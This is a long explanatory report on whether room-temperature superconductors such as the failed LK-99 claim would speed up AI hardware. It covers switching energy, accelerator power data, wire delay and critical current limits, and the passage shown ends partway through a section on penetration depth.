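# Room-temperature superconductors, AI hardware and the time to AGI

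## What a room-temperature superconductor is and why it was linked to AI

A superconductor is a material that carries electric current without resistance once its temperature falls low enough. In an ordinary metal such as copper, electrons lose energy as heat when they scatter off flaws and vibrating atoms. In a superconductor, the electrons form pairs, the pairs move together, and scattering no longer takes energy out of a steady current. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury cooled to about four degrees above absolute zero. Most MRI scanners use superconducting magnets, which need heavy cooling. A room-temperature superconductor would have no resistance at everyday temperatures, and to be of much use in a computer it would also have to work at normal pressure. Nobody has made one. At normal pressure, the confirmed superconductor with the highest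 working temperature still has to be kept more than 100 °C below freezing.

A superconductor has zero resistance only within certain limits. The critical temperature is the temperature below which the material superconducts. The critical field is the strongest magnetic field in which it can superconduct, and the critical current density is the most current per unit of cross-sectional area that it can carry without resistance. A physicist commenting on *My current LK99 questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the critical current density falls as the temperature or the magnetic field rises. A material just under its critical temperature can therefore carry almost no current without resistance, so an engineer can learn little about its usefulness from the critical temperature alone.

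The link to AI is through accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do the vast number of multiplications and additions in an AI model. Better accelerators could bring AGI (an AI that matches people across most cognitive work) closer in two ways. They could get faster, so that a training run takes weeks instead of months and researchers learn sooner what works. Or they could stay at the same speed but cost less to buy and run, so that the same budget and electricity supply allow more computing. For example, if a data centre's power supply is fixed and its accelerators come to need half as much energy per operation, it can do twice the computing without any chip running faster. How many years either gain would save is a separate question, and forecasters already disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

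### The LK-99 claim and how it failed

Most discussion of superconductors and AI dates from a few weeks in the summer of 2023. On 22 July, a South Korean group posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. One of them, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), reported a critical temperature above 400 K (about 127 °C) at atmospheric pressure. The group's apparatus could go no hotter, so they treated the figure as a minimum.

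They presented both electrical and magnetic evidence. The resistivity of one sample jumped near 105 °C, and they regarded it as zero below about 60 °C. Superconductors also expel magnetic fields, and they reported that one sample repelled a field about 5,450 times as strongly as graphite does, but another only about 23 times as strongly. A video showed a small piece partly floating over a magnet, though the group admitted that the levitation was "not perfect". The recipe needed only common ingredients and a few rounds of heating in a furnace, so other laboratories could try it within days.

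The first attempts to reproduce LK-99 were discouraging. Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, followed the published heat treatment at India's National Physical Laboratory and found no bulk superconductivity at room temperature. The jump in resistivity that Lee and colleagues in Korea had reported at 104.8 °C came from copper sulphide formed during the synthesis. They wrote that the sulphur in one ingredient, lead sulphate, evaporated in the last step, but some of it had combined with the copper. Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at 104 °C, as the chemist Prashant Jain pointed out in work that *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) cites.

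Zhu, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured pure copper sulphide and LK-99 that contained it in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023). Resistivity dropped sharply at around 385 K (112 °C), which looked like a superconducting transition, but it never reached zero. The change also happened at different temperatures on heating and on cooling, which points to a rearrangement of the crystal.

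Pure LK-99 could still have been a superconductor. Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023), in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, grew crystals without the impurity and found them transparent and highly insulating, which ruled out superconductivity in the composition they made. Later that year, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reported a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres for a sample free of copper sulphide. Copper's resistivity is about 1.7 millionths of an ohm-centimetre, so the sample conducts at least 10¹⁶ times worse than ordinary copper wire (own arithmetic). Some magnetic anomalies at low temperature took longer to explain, and *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) traces them mainly to covellite, another copper sulphide.

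A solid-state chemist had guessed this in a LessWrong comment before most of these results were widely known, writing that the samples were probably about 99% LK-99 and 1% some unknown phase with odd properties.

### What people expected it to do for computing and AI

While LK-99 still seemed to be a possible room-temperature superconductor, expectations were very high. Tom's Hardware's *Superconductor Breakthrough Findings Replicated, Twice, in Preliminary Testing* compared the possible breakthrough to the invention of the transistor. Tom's Guide's *New room-temperature superconductor could change computing forever* described future phones and laptops that would not need today's cooling, though it said they might take years to arrive. In *Super/Semiconductors*, a later essay on the episode, Pasek recalls a Twitter thread with more than 30 million views whose writer called LK-99 the biggest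 physics discovery of his lifetime. She writes that people hoped such a material would let data centres run without cooling and quantum computers run without refrigeration.

Specialists have also expressed high hopes, some of which continued after the LK-99 claim failed. In Communications of the ACM's *Room-Temperature Superconductivity Heats Up*, Thomas Conte of Georgia Tech expects superconducting pulses to help neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates nerve cells) and to cut the power that data centres need. Elie Track, chief technology officer of HYPRES, which sells superconducting circuits, suggests data centres could use less than a tenth of the energy they use today if engineers can control the material's properties. Neither man offers a calculation in the article.

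Sam Stanwyck, a physicist who works on quantum computing at Nvidia, the maker of most AI accelerators, discussed the technology in The Decoder's interview *What LK-99 could have meant for HPC, quantum and AI*, as evidence against LK-99 mounted. He thought that current without loss could transform nearly every area of technology, and that a room-temperature superconductor could make processors and the links between them much more efficient. But he expected a "very long and uncertain path" from a promising material to products. Graphene took decades to have any commercial effect. The copper-oxide superconductors of the 1980s work at higher temperatures than the older metals but are used less because they are tricky to handle. He thought computing would be especially slow to adopt a new material because its fabrication, architecture and software are so specialised. He would first ask how stable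 the material is and how easy it is to make.

Stanwyck expected the material to appear first in the interconnects of supercomputers, the links that carry data, rather than in transistors. Today's machines use most of their power to move bits between logic operations, and comparatively little on the operations themselves. Superconducting interconnects would therefore make supercomputers more efficient, and perhaps more numerous, but would not dramatically increase the available compute. Quantum computers with superconducting qubits would still need low temperatures to keep noise down, though a better superconductor could help with magnets for the cooling equipment and with links to ordinary computers. He did not expect AI to move to quantum machines for some time anyway, because GPUs had not yet hit a limit for AI.

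Nvidia has an obvious interest in the present technology, so Stanwyck's argument matters more than the job title. The claim about delay seems sound, though it rests on a few precedents. The claim about compute is harder to accept. If moving data takes 80% of a machine's energy and superconducting links remove all of it, the same electricity would support five times as much computing (own arithmetic), which most people would call a step change. Stanwyck's conclusion holds only if adoption is slow or the links save much less energy. The links quite likely would save much less, because a transistor has to spend energy charging a wire even when the wire has no resistance.

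Forum users immediately asked how LK-99 would affect AI timelines, and some expected computing power to increase sharply within a few years. One commenter under *My current LK99 questions* argued that LK-99 would instead slow AI development if it were real and the economic gains came soon, because people who wanted progress by any means would have something else to push for and society would have more slack to act sanely. Another added that the boom might draw investment away from AI, since few other investments were competing for the money.

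Others replied that if a discovery made AGI slightly cheaper to build, it would raise the return on investing in AGI and so attract more money. Participants also discussed at length the possibility of cheap, portable fMRI scanners. Current fMRI scanners, which measure brain activity, rely on large superconducting magnets. Some hoped cheap, portable ones would help safety researchers see when their own thinking was going well, but one participant doubted that scans could show anything so subtle. Another thought the brain data would speed up AI far more than any diversion of money would slow it.

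Nobody in the thread put numbers on any of this. Timing does support the diversion argument, because cheaper chips would take years to arrive, while investors can move money in a week, and Korean and Chinese technology shares did jump in early August 2023. But a rise in superconductor shares is weak evidence that anyone would have spent less on AI.

### Cables, wires and logic need different materials

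An engineer would want at least three different superconductor products, and a material that suits one might be useless for the others. Much of the excitement treated them as a single product.

A superconducting power cable has to carry thousands of amperes, so it needs a high critical current density. It also has to keep superconducting in the magnetic field its own current creates. Manufacturers must be able to make it in long, flexible lengths, which is a problem for a brittle ceramic.

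Wires on a chip or between chips carry tiny currents, but their cross-sections are so small that the current density can be high. A wire 20 nanometres wide and 40 nanometres high carrying 10 microamperes has a current density of about 1.25 million amperes per square centimetre (own arithmetic, with round figures for the wire). Lee and colleagues measured their resistivity curve with 30 milliamperes through a pellet of 4.8 by 10.1 by 1.2 millimetres, which is about half an ampere per square centimetre if the current ran along the longest side. This was a test current, not the material's limit, but it shows how far a laboratory demonstration can be from the conditions in a chip. The material would also have to work as a very thin film and survive the heat of chip manufacture.

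A material that makes excellent cable could still be unsuitable for superconducting logic because it forms poor Josephson junctions. These junctions, each made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, are the basic switches in superconducting logic, and a processor would need enormous numbers of nearly identical ones. Alan Kadin, a consultant and former professor of electrical engineering, told Communications of the ACM that the compounds in these devices had not yet reached the level of integration that modern electronics needs.

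Some materials that are not superconductors can also carry current without resistance. Fuhrer (2023), in *Hopes fade for ‘room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues*, describes one such class, topological insulators. They carry too little current for powerful magnets, but he thinks they could transmit the small signals inside computer chips. So far, the versions that need no magnetic field work only at very low temperatures.

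### Why 300 K would not be enough

Room temperature is about 300 K, or 27 °C. A busy processor often runs at 60 to 90 °C, where a material with a critical temperature of 300 K would be an ordinary resistive conductor. A critical temperature slightly above the chip's would hardly help, because the maximum current and magnetic field at which a material superconducts fall to zero as it approaches its critical temperature.

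Textbook approximations for conventional superconductors give a rough estimate of the margin. If *T* is the working temperature and *T*c the critical temperature, both in kelvin, the critical field is proportional to 1 − (*T*/*T*c)², and the highest possible current density is proportional to that quantity to the power 3/2. The results below, calculated for this report, are for a chip at 85 °C (358 K).

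| Critical temperature | Critical field left, as a share of its value near absolute zero | Critical current density left, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | none | none |
| 360 K (87 °C) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 20% | 9% |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 49% | 34% |

A new kind of superconductor might follow a different curve, and 9% of a very large current density could be enough. Designers would still want a margin for hot spots on the chip and flaws in the film, so a critical temperature of 400 K looks close to the minimum. Operators could instead chill the chip, which is far easier than cooling it with liquid helium, but the refrigeration would use some of the energy that the superconductor saved.

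LK-99 would have been marginal even if every measurement had been right. Lee and colleagues regarded their sample's resistivity as zero only below about 60 °C, the low end of the working range of many processors. Links between racks stay cooler than the chips, so they could use a material with a lower critical temperature, but 300 K would be too low. By the same formula, a material with that critical temperature would have less than 0.2% of its critical current density in air at 25 °C.

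## Where an AI chip's heat comes from and what limits its clock speed

A processor turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat. Superconducting wires could eliminate only the heat caused by wire resistance, which is a small part of the total in a modern chip.

Most of an AI chip's heat comes from switching. To change a bit from 0 to 1, a transistor connects a wire to the power supply, and charge flows onto the wire until the wire reaches the supply voltage. To change the bit back, another transistor drains the charge away. Transistors also leak a little current when they are nominally off, which heats the chip even when it is idle. The metal wires that spread the supply current across the chip also produce heat because they have resistance.

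*Energy Calculus* (2026) groups leakage, memory refresh and clock signal distribution together as static power, which a GPU draws whenever it is on. *AMMA* (2026) profiled an Nvidia H100 GPU running part of a large language model and found that static power was 125 W out of 693 W, or 18%.

The share of power wasted in the supply wires equals the share of voltage lost across them. A chip that draws 1,000 W at 0.8 V takes 1,250 amperes. If the voltage drops by 5% across the chip, the supply wires turn 50 W into heat (own arithmetic; the 0.8 V and the 5% are assumptions). Converters and cables waste additional power before it reaches the chip. Superconducting supply wires would save the whole 50 W, but they would not affect leakage, which flows through the transistors. Switching produces the most heat, and the effect of zero resistance on it is less obvious.

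### Why a wire without resistance still costs energy to switch

A wire and the transistor gates connected to it store charge. The amount they store per volt is their capacitance, *C*. Charging them to a voltage *V* takes a charge of *CV*, and a supply that delivers this charge at a constant voltage *V* provides *CV*² of energy. The wire and gates store only half of that, *CV*²/2, because their voltage starts at zero and the charge arrives, on average, at half the full voltage. The other half is lost as heat during charging.

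The resistance *R* in the path makes no difference to this loss. The current starts at *V*/*R* and dies away as e^(−*t*/*RC*), so the heat is

∫ *I*²*R* d*t* = (*V*²/*R*) × (*RC*/2) = *CV*²/2

and *R* cancels. With a tenth of the resistance, the circuit heats ten times as fast for a tenth of the time.

*From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits* (Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same total for circuits that also have inductance and emit radio waves. *Active charge and discharge of a capacitor* (2025) reports measurements on a real circuit that confirm the formula for the heat. When the wire discharges, the stored half also turns into heat, so a full cycle dissipates about *CV*², the figure *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) gives for conventional CMOS.

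Replacing a copper wire with a superconducting one leaves the chip just as hot, because the heat the copper would have produced appears in the transistor instead. *Computing with Non-equilibrium Ratchets* (2013) uses a transistor with a resistance of about 1,390 ohms as its example. A copper wire 20 nanometres wide, 40 nanometres high and 10 micrometres long has a resistance of about 210 ohms at copper's ordinary resistivity, though wires this narrow have more resistance in practice. If the capacitance is at the far end of the wire, the wire produces 13% of the heat and the transistor 87% (own arithmetic). With a superconducting wire, the transistor produces all of it.

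If the transistor had no resistance either, the circuit would ring. Charge would overshoot and flow back and forth as energy passed between the wire's capacitance and its inductance (the magnetic field around the current). Singh and colleagues find that as the resistance approaches zero, the circuit loses most of the energy as radiation. They remark that superconductors suppress the heat but not necessarily the radiation. A real chip is far from ringing. Assuming round figures of 0.2 femtofarads of capacitance and 1 picohenry of inductance per micrometre of wire, ringing needs a total resistance below about 140 ohms (own arithmetic), a tenth of the transistor's resistance in the example. The large transistors that drive long wires could come closer to that threshold, and ringing in a superconducting wire might then cause false signals.

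The loss shrinks if the supply voltage rises slowly while the wire charges, because the voltage across the transistor then stays small. This technique is called adiabatic switching. According to *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), a ramp lasting a time *T*, much longer than *RC*, cuts the loss to a fraction 2*RC*/*T* of *CV*²/2. For the same transistor and a 2-femtofarad wire, cutting the loss to a tenth takes a ramp of about 56 trillionths of a second, twenty times *RC* (own arithmetic). Signals pass through many gates in each clock cycle, so these delays add up. The supply also has to rise and fall in step with the logic. *Computing with Non-equilibrium Ratchets* points out that the ordinary loss returns if a transistor turns on while the supply is at its peak. Lower resistance would help an adiabatic circuit, but most of the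 resistance is in the transistor, and today's accelerators use ordinary switching.

### How heat came to limit the clock

Since each full cycle costs *CV*², the switching power of a whole chip is

*P* = α*CV*²*f*

where *C* is now the chip's total capacitance, *f* is the clock frequency and α, the activity, is the average share of the capacitance that charges and discharges in each clock cycle. A chip that spends 800 W on switching at 0.8 V and 1.2 GHz charges and discharges about one microfarad in every cycle (own arithmetic). Resistance does not appear in the equation. It affects the clock in another way, through RC delay, the time a signal loses because a wire's resistance slows the charging of its capacitance. The clock cannot tick faster than signals can get through the slowest chain of gates and wires.

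For about three decades, chipmakers could raise clock speeds without making chips produce more heat per square centimetre. With each generation, they shrank every dimension to about 0.7 of its previous size and lowered the voltage in proportion. Capacitance per transistor also fell to 0.7 of its previous value, so with a clock 1.4 times as fast, each transistor used about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4) and took up half the area.

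In the mid-2000s, the supply voltage stopped falling much below one volt. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes it slower. But lowering the threshold lets more current leak, at room temperature up to ten times as much for every 60-millivolt reduction. If the voltage stays constant, shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed as before leaves each transistor's power unchanged but halves its area, which doubles the heat per square centimetre. So designers kept clock speeds at a few gigahertz and used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel.

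Processors give off about 100 W of heat per square centimetre, ten times as much as an electric hot plate, according to Tolpygo's *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016). He writes that this heat limits their clock speed to about 4 GHz and forces designers to leave some transistors unpowered at any moment.

AI accelerators have similar power densities. An Nvidia A100 draws 400 W and has a chip of 826 square millimetres, which gives 48 W per square centimetre. The later H100 draws 700 W with a chip of 814 square millimetres, or 86 W per square centimetre. The B200 draws 1,000 W over two chips, which gives 62 W per square centimetre if each chip measures about 800 square millimetres (own arithmetic). These averages are somewhat too high because they include power that goes to the memory beside the chip, but hot spots on the chip can exceed them.

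Accelerators run well below 4 GHz because a lower clock speed allows a lower voltage, and energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage. A chip with many slow arithmetic units therefore does more work per watt than one with a few fast ones.

*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows how directly power now sets the clock speed of Nvidia's B200. The test was to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, the kind of work that takes up most of the time in training a language model. The best routine in Nvidia's library used 403.4 millijoules and 482,000 clock cycles. At the chip's limit of 1,000 W, that takes about 0.4 milliseconds, so the clock was running at roughly 1.2 GHz (own arithmetic). For the first few hundred milliseconds after idling, the chip can draw about 1,100 W, and during that time it ran at about 1.39 GHz. The wires and transistors were the same in both cases,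 so for this work the slower clock came from the power limit and could not have come from wire delay.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a routine that moves less data. It took 0.6% more clock cycles than Nvidia's but used 5.6% less energy, which let the chip run at a higher clock speed and finish 5.19% faster. When they removed the routine's features one at a time, the version with the fewest cycles was the slowest because it used the most energy. Faster wires could not have sped up any of these runs unless they also saved energy.

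### Does moving data cost more than arithmetic?

Engineers measure these amounts of energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule, or pJ). The basic step in an AI model is a multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for the A100, and the values below are those figures converted to a common unit.

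| Operation on an A100 | Energy per bit | Energy per 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add in a matrix unit | – | 1.4 pJ |
| Read from memory inside a processor core | 1.6 pJ | 25 pJ |
| Read from the cache that all cores share | 4.7 pJ | 75 pJ |
| Read from stacked memory beside the chip | 13.1 pJ | 210 pJ |
| Send over a link to another GPU | 8 pJ | 128 pJ |

For the newer H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.04 pJ per multiply-add and 11.7 pJ per bit from stacked memory. The two sets of figures agree well, but both rest on microbenchmarks by Antepara and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The figure for the link is older, from a 2020 talk, and leaves out the energy used to read and write the data at either end.

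The B200 used 0.73 pJ per multiply-add over the whole matrix multiplication, including data movement and static power (our calculation from Liu and colleagues' measurements). It multiplied 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which takes less energy.

The shared-cache figure is the closest measured value for the energy needed to move a bit across the chip, but much of that energy is probably used outside the wire. At 0.8 V, a bare 20-millimetre wire with a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre uses about 1.3 pJ each time its voltage changes (own arithmetic). The amplifiers along the wire, the cache's memory cells and the circuits that route the data also use energy. Similarly, Karfakis and colleagues assign 4.6 of stacked memory's 13.1 pJ per bit to the memory itself and 8.5 to overhead on the GPU.

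Many engineers hold that moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. Stanwyck's argument about supercomputers depended on this, and *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) repeats it for current machines in general. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Horowitz's figures for 45-nanometre chips, a technology of the late 2000s. The figures are 0.4 to 3.7 pJ for an arithmetic operation and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for a 64-bit read from off-chip memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) uses them to calculate that the read takes 325 to 650 times as much energy as the operation.

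The energy gap between reading memory and doing arithmetic has narrowed but is still large. On the A100, reading a 16-bit number from stacked memory takes about 150 times as much energy as a multiply-add. If an accelerator had to fetch new numbers from memory for every operation, arithmetic would account for a tiny share of its power use.

Matrix multiplication avoids this by using each number many times. In Liu and colleagues' example, every number takes part in 8,192 multiply-adds. Each multiply-add needs two numbers, so a chip that read each matrix only once would fetch one number for every 4,096 multiply-adds. At the A100's energy per fetch, that adds 0.05 pJ to the 1.4 pJ of arithmetic in each multiply-add (own arithmetic).

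Real chips cannot keep all their data close to where it is used, so they read many numbers repeatedly. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that data movement used only 17.9% of the energy of the standard routine on the B200, which makes the common claim about data movement wrong for large matrix multiplications. Reads from the shared cache used 8.0%, reads from stacked memory 3.8%, transfers between the B200's two chips 3.1%, and receiving the data in the cores 3.0%.

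The 17.9% leaves out the short wires inside the arithmetic units, which also have capacitance, so wires as a whole account for a larger share of the chip's switching heat. Superconducting versions of the same wires would not reduce this heat, because each switch dissipates *CV*²/2 whatever the wires' resistance.

### Work that waits for memory

The common claim does hold when the chip uses each number only a few times. Such work is usually memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units wait for data and memory bandwidth (the amount of data the processor can read or write each second) limits the speed. In compute-bound work, the data arrive in time and the speed of the arithmetic units is the limit.

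An engineer can tell which applies by comparing the operations a program does per byte of data with the operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The peak assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because one number in each is zero. Without this shortcut, the H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The H200 NVL, which has the same generation of arithmetic units but faster memory, can do about 174 (own arithmetic).

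Training is largely compute-bound, and so is processing a user's prompt, because the chip can apply each of the model's weights (its stored numbers) to thousands of words at once. When writing the answer, however, a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. With 16-bit weights and a single user, the chip does one operation per byte it reads. An H100 would have to serve about 295 users at once before its arithmetic units became the bottleneck, even ignoring the data it must read separately for each user.

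Energy follows the same pattern. For a single user, the H100 uses about 187 pJ to read each weight and 1.04 pJ to compute with it, so reading takes over 99% of the two combined. The two amounts become equal at about 180 users (own arithmetic from Vartziotis and colleagues' figures).

*AMMA* measured the H100's power use in an extreme case, the attention step for one user with a long text. In this step, the language model uses information from all the text so far. The chip used 5% of its arithmetic capacity but drew 693 W, almost its full 700 W. Stacked memory took less than 200 W, and about 370 W went to the on-chip network, the cache and control circuits in the cores. Part of this breakdown comes from a model of the chip, so the split is less certain than the total.

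*CompPow* (2026) found a similar contrast on a GPU whose arithmetic units are on different chips from its memory connections. The arithmetic chips used the most power during matrix multiplication, while the chip with the memory connections used the most when the GPUs were only exchanging data.

A gain in one part of the hardware may also do little until engineers change how they use it. Karfakis and colleagues modelled the effect of doubling a GPU cluster's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed, one at a time. With the software settings unchanged, no upgrade cut the energy per token by more than 6%. After they searched for better settings, doubling the bandwidth cut it by 26% when a large model was writing answers. Doubling the arithmetic speed cut it by 31%, because the system could then serve more users together and share each read of the weights among them. These are simulations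 of machines that nobody has built, but they suggest that a simple sum could underestimate the benefit of better wires as well as overestimate it.

### Amdahl's law

With the settings fixed, Amdahl's law gives the most that an improvement to one part can achieve. If a part that takes up a fraction *p* of the run time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a program spends 30% of its time waiting for signals to travel along wires. Wires twice as fast would make it 1.18 times faster. Wires with no delay at all would make it 1/0.7, or 1.43, times faster, and no improvement in the wires could do better, because the other 70% of the time would remain.

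Eliminating the 17.9% of energy that goes to data movement in Liu and colleagues' matrix multiplication could let the chip do 1.22 times as much work per joule. Its speed would increase by less, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which increases the energy each remaining operation uses.

For one user's attention step on the H100, everything except static power makes up 82% of the total, and removing all of it would cut power by a factor of 5.5 (own arithmetic). Stanwyck's view that moving bits uses most of the power therefore fits this kind of work much better than training. Even superconducting wires could not achieve that full reduction, because much of that 82% goes into memory cells and control circuits, and the wires would still need charging.

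## What superconducting wires would change in ordinary chips

Superconducting wires would leave the heat a chip produces from switching almost unchanged, but signals would reach the end of a long wire sooner. The difference is tiny on short wires, and most wires on a chip are short.

### Why long copper wires are slow

A wire of length *l* has an RC delay of about 0.4*rcl*², where *r* and *c* are its resistance and capacitance per unit of length. Doubling the length doubles the total resistance and capacitance, so the delay quadruples. With a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, the 20 by 40 nanometre copper wire in the earlier example has an RC delay of 0.17 picoseconds (trillionths of a second, or ps) over 10 micrometres, 17 ps over 100 micrometres and 1,700 ps over a millimetre (own arithmetic). A clock cycle at 1.2 GHz lasts about 830 ps.

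*The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) projected that the short wires inside a block of circuits would shrink along with the transistors, so the ratio of their delay to gate delay would stay constant or grow only slowly. Wires that cross the whole chip do not get shorter, and their delay grows relative to gate delay.

Copper also conducts worse in thin wires. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre even at constant resistivity, and resistivity rises as wires get thinner. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres between collisions at room temperature, according to *Influence of quantum-mechanical boundary roughness resistance on copper nanolines* (2009), so in a narrower wire it tends to hit the surface first. Electrons also scatter at grain boundaries, the borders between the metal's crystals. *Grain boundary effects on electronic transport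 in metals* (2009) estimates that these boundaries add 42% to 110% to the resistivity of a 32-nanometre wire if the crystals are as wide as the wire.

*Electron transport properties of sub-3-nm diameter copper nanowires* (2016) describes conflicting experimental results on whether surfaces or grain boundaries matter more. Better manufacturing could not solve the whole problem. Hegde and Bowen (2016) calculated in *Lower limits of line resistance in nanocrystalline Back End of Line* that the resistance of very narrow copper wires would rise steeply even without scattering, because electrons in such a small space have fewer quantum states available to carry current.

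Designers speed up a long wire by dividing it into segments and putting a repeater, a small amplifier made from transistors, at the start of each one. Ten segments each have a hundredth of the full wire's RC delay, so the total falls to a tenth, plus the delay of the repeaters. Pan and Naeemi (2017), in *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*, give formulas for a wire with the best number and size of repeaters. For ordinary transistors they simplify to

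*t* ≈ 2.5 *l* √(*R*₀*C*₀*rc*)

*E* ≈ 1.76 × ½*clV*²

where *t* is the delay, *E* the energy per signal change, *V* the supply voltage, and *R*₀ and *C*₀ the output resistance and input capacitance of the smallest repeater. The delay now grows in proportion to length instead of its square. It also depends only on the square root of the wire's resistance, so a metal with half of copper's resistivity would cut it by just 29%.

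Wire resistance does not appear in the energy formula. With a better metal, a designer would use fewer but larger repeaters, which together would still add 76% to the energy of the bare wire. Many designers choose smaller repeaters. Ho and colleagues calculate that accepting 13% more delay reduces total capacitance by 30%. Repeaters also take up silicon area, and each one needs connections down through all the layers of metal. According to a 2004 study cited by Pan and Naeemi, more than half of a chip's logic cells may be repeaters.

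### What remains at zero resistance

With *r* = 0 the delay formula wrongly gives zero, because it ignores inductance. A current has to build up a magnetic field around the wire, and this limits a signal's speed to 1/√(*Lc*), where *L* is the inductance per unit of length. In a uniform insulator, this limit is the speed of light in that material. In silicon dioxide it is about half the speed of light in a vacuum, which means a delay of 6.6 ps per millimetre. On real chips the current often returns by a roundabout path, which adds inductance. Ho and colleagues give an inductance of 0.2 to 0.5 picohenries per micrometre. With a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, the delay is 6 to 10 ps per millimetre (own arithmetic).

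A superconductor has exactly zero resistance only for a steady current. Rapidly changing currents lose a little energy, and the loss increases as the frequency rises or the material approaches its critical temperature. The estimates below exclude this loss.

Hassan, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Optimization of On-Chip Interconnects for Cryogenic Operation*, simulated a 4-millimetre wire in a 14-nanometre chip technology. With six segments and a 0.8 V supply, a signal took 641 ps to cross the wire, or about 160 ps per millimetre. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) derives almost the same delay, 155 ps per millimetre, from industry roadmap data for a 28-nanometre chip. The table scales both delays to a 20-millimetre chip.

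| Wire across 20 mm | Delay | Clock cycles at 1.2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Wire with repeaters, 14-nanometre technology | 3,200 ps | 3.8 |
| Wire with repeaters, 28-nanometre technology | 3,100 ps | 3.7 |
| Lossless wire in silicon dioxide | 130 ps | 0.16 |

A lossless wire would therefore be about 24 times as fast (own arithmetic). But engineers can get most of this gain with ordinary metal if they make the wire wide enough. *Near speed-of-light signaling over on-chip electrical interconnects* (Chang, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2003) reports signals that crossed 20 millimetres of aluminium in 283 ps. That is about half the speed of light in silicon dioxide and five times as fast as with repeaters in the same technology. The design needs pairs of wires 16 micrometres wide, hundreds of times the width of the thinnest wires on a chip (Schinkel, 2005, *A 3Gbps/ch Transceiver for RC-limited On-Chip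 Interconnects*). Wide wires also have more capacitance and so use more energy per bit (Jose, 2006, *Pulsed Current-Mode Signaling for Nearly Speed-of-Light Intrachip Communication*).

The main promise of superconductors is a wire that is both fast and thin. Their critical current density and the extra inductance that appears in thin superconducting wires make this harder to achieve.

### How much current a thin wire can carry

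A wire of 20 by 40 nanometres has a cross-section of 8 × 10⁻¹² cm². It can carry up to 8 microamperes without resistance if its critical current density is 10⁶ A/cm², but only 8 nanoamperes if it is 10³ A/cm².

Transistors deliver much more current than that. Hassan and colleagues simulated a loop of 31 logic gates with and without 10 micrometres of wire after each gate. The wire added 1.2 femtofarads per gate and slowed the loop from 3.96 to 2.65 GHz, which implies that each gate delivers about 240 microamperes while it switches. That is 30 times the superconducting wire's limit at 10⁶ A/cm² and 30,000 times its limit at 10³ A/cm². Charging the wire within those limits would take about 120 ps at 10⁶ A/cm² and 120,000 ps, or roughly 140 clock cycles, at 10³ A/cm² (own arithmetic). With copper, the gate charges the same wire in a few picoseconds.

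To carry the full 240 microamperes, the material would need a critical current density of 3 × 10⁷ A/cm² at a working chip's temperature of 85 °C. *Route to Room-Temperature Superconductivity from a Practical Point of View* (2007) argues that a practical room-temperature superconductor would need a critical temperature above about 450 K. By the textbook formula used earlier, a material with a critical temperature of 450 K would keep 22% of its critical current density at 85 °C, so it would need about 1.4 × 10⁸ A/cm² near absolute zero (own arithmetic). Good films of today's copper-oxide superconductors carry a few million A/cm² in liquid nitrogen.

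If the current exceeded the limit, the wire would briefly become resistive, and in that state the copper oxides are far more resistive than copper. Copper tolerates short peaks much better because the gradual damage from current depends mainly on the average current over time.

The upper layers of a chip have room for thicker wires, but fast signals there also need more current. With 0.5 picohenries and 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, a lossless line behaves like a 50-ohm resistor while a signal is travelling along it, so a matched driver with a 0.8 V supply sends about 8 milliamperes into it. If the superconductor can carry 10⁶ A/cm², the wire needs a cross-section of 0.8 square micrometres, which is reasonable for a chip's top layer. At 10³ A/cm², it would have to be about 28 micrometres wide and high (own arithmetic), and the aluminium line would be the better choice.

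### Why a very thin superconductor slows signals

A magnetic field reaches only a short way into a superconductor, to a distance called the magnetic penetration depth (λ), which is often 100 to 200 nanometres at low temperature. In a thick wire, the current flows in a surface layer about this deep. A wire much thinner than λ has no room for such a layer, so fewer electron pairs carry the current and each has to move faster.

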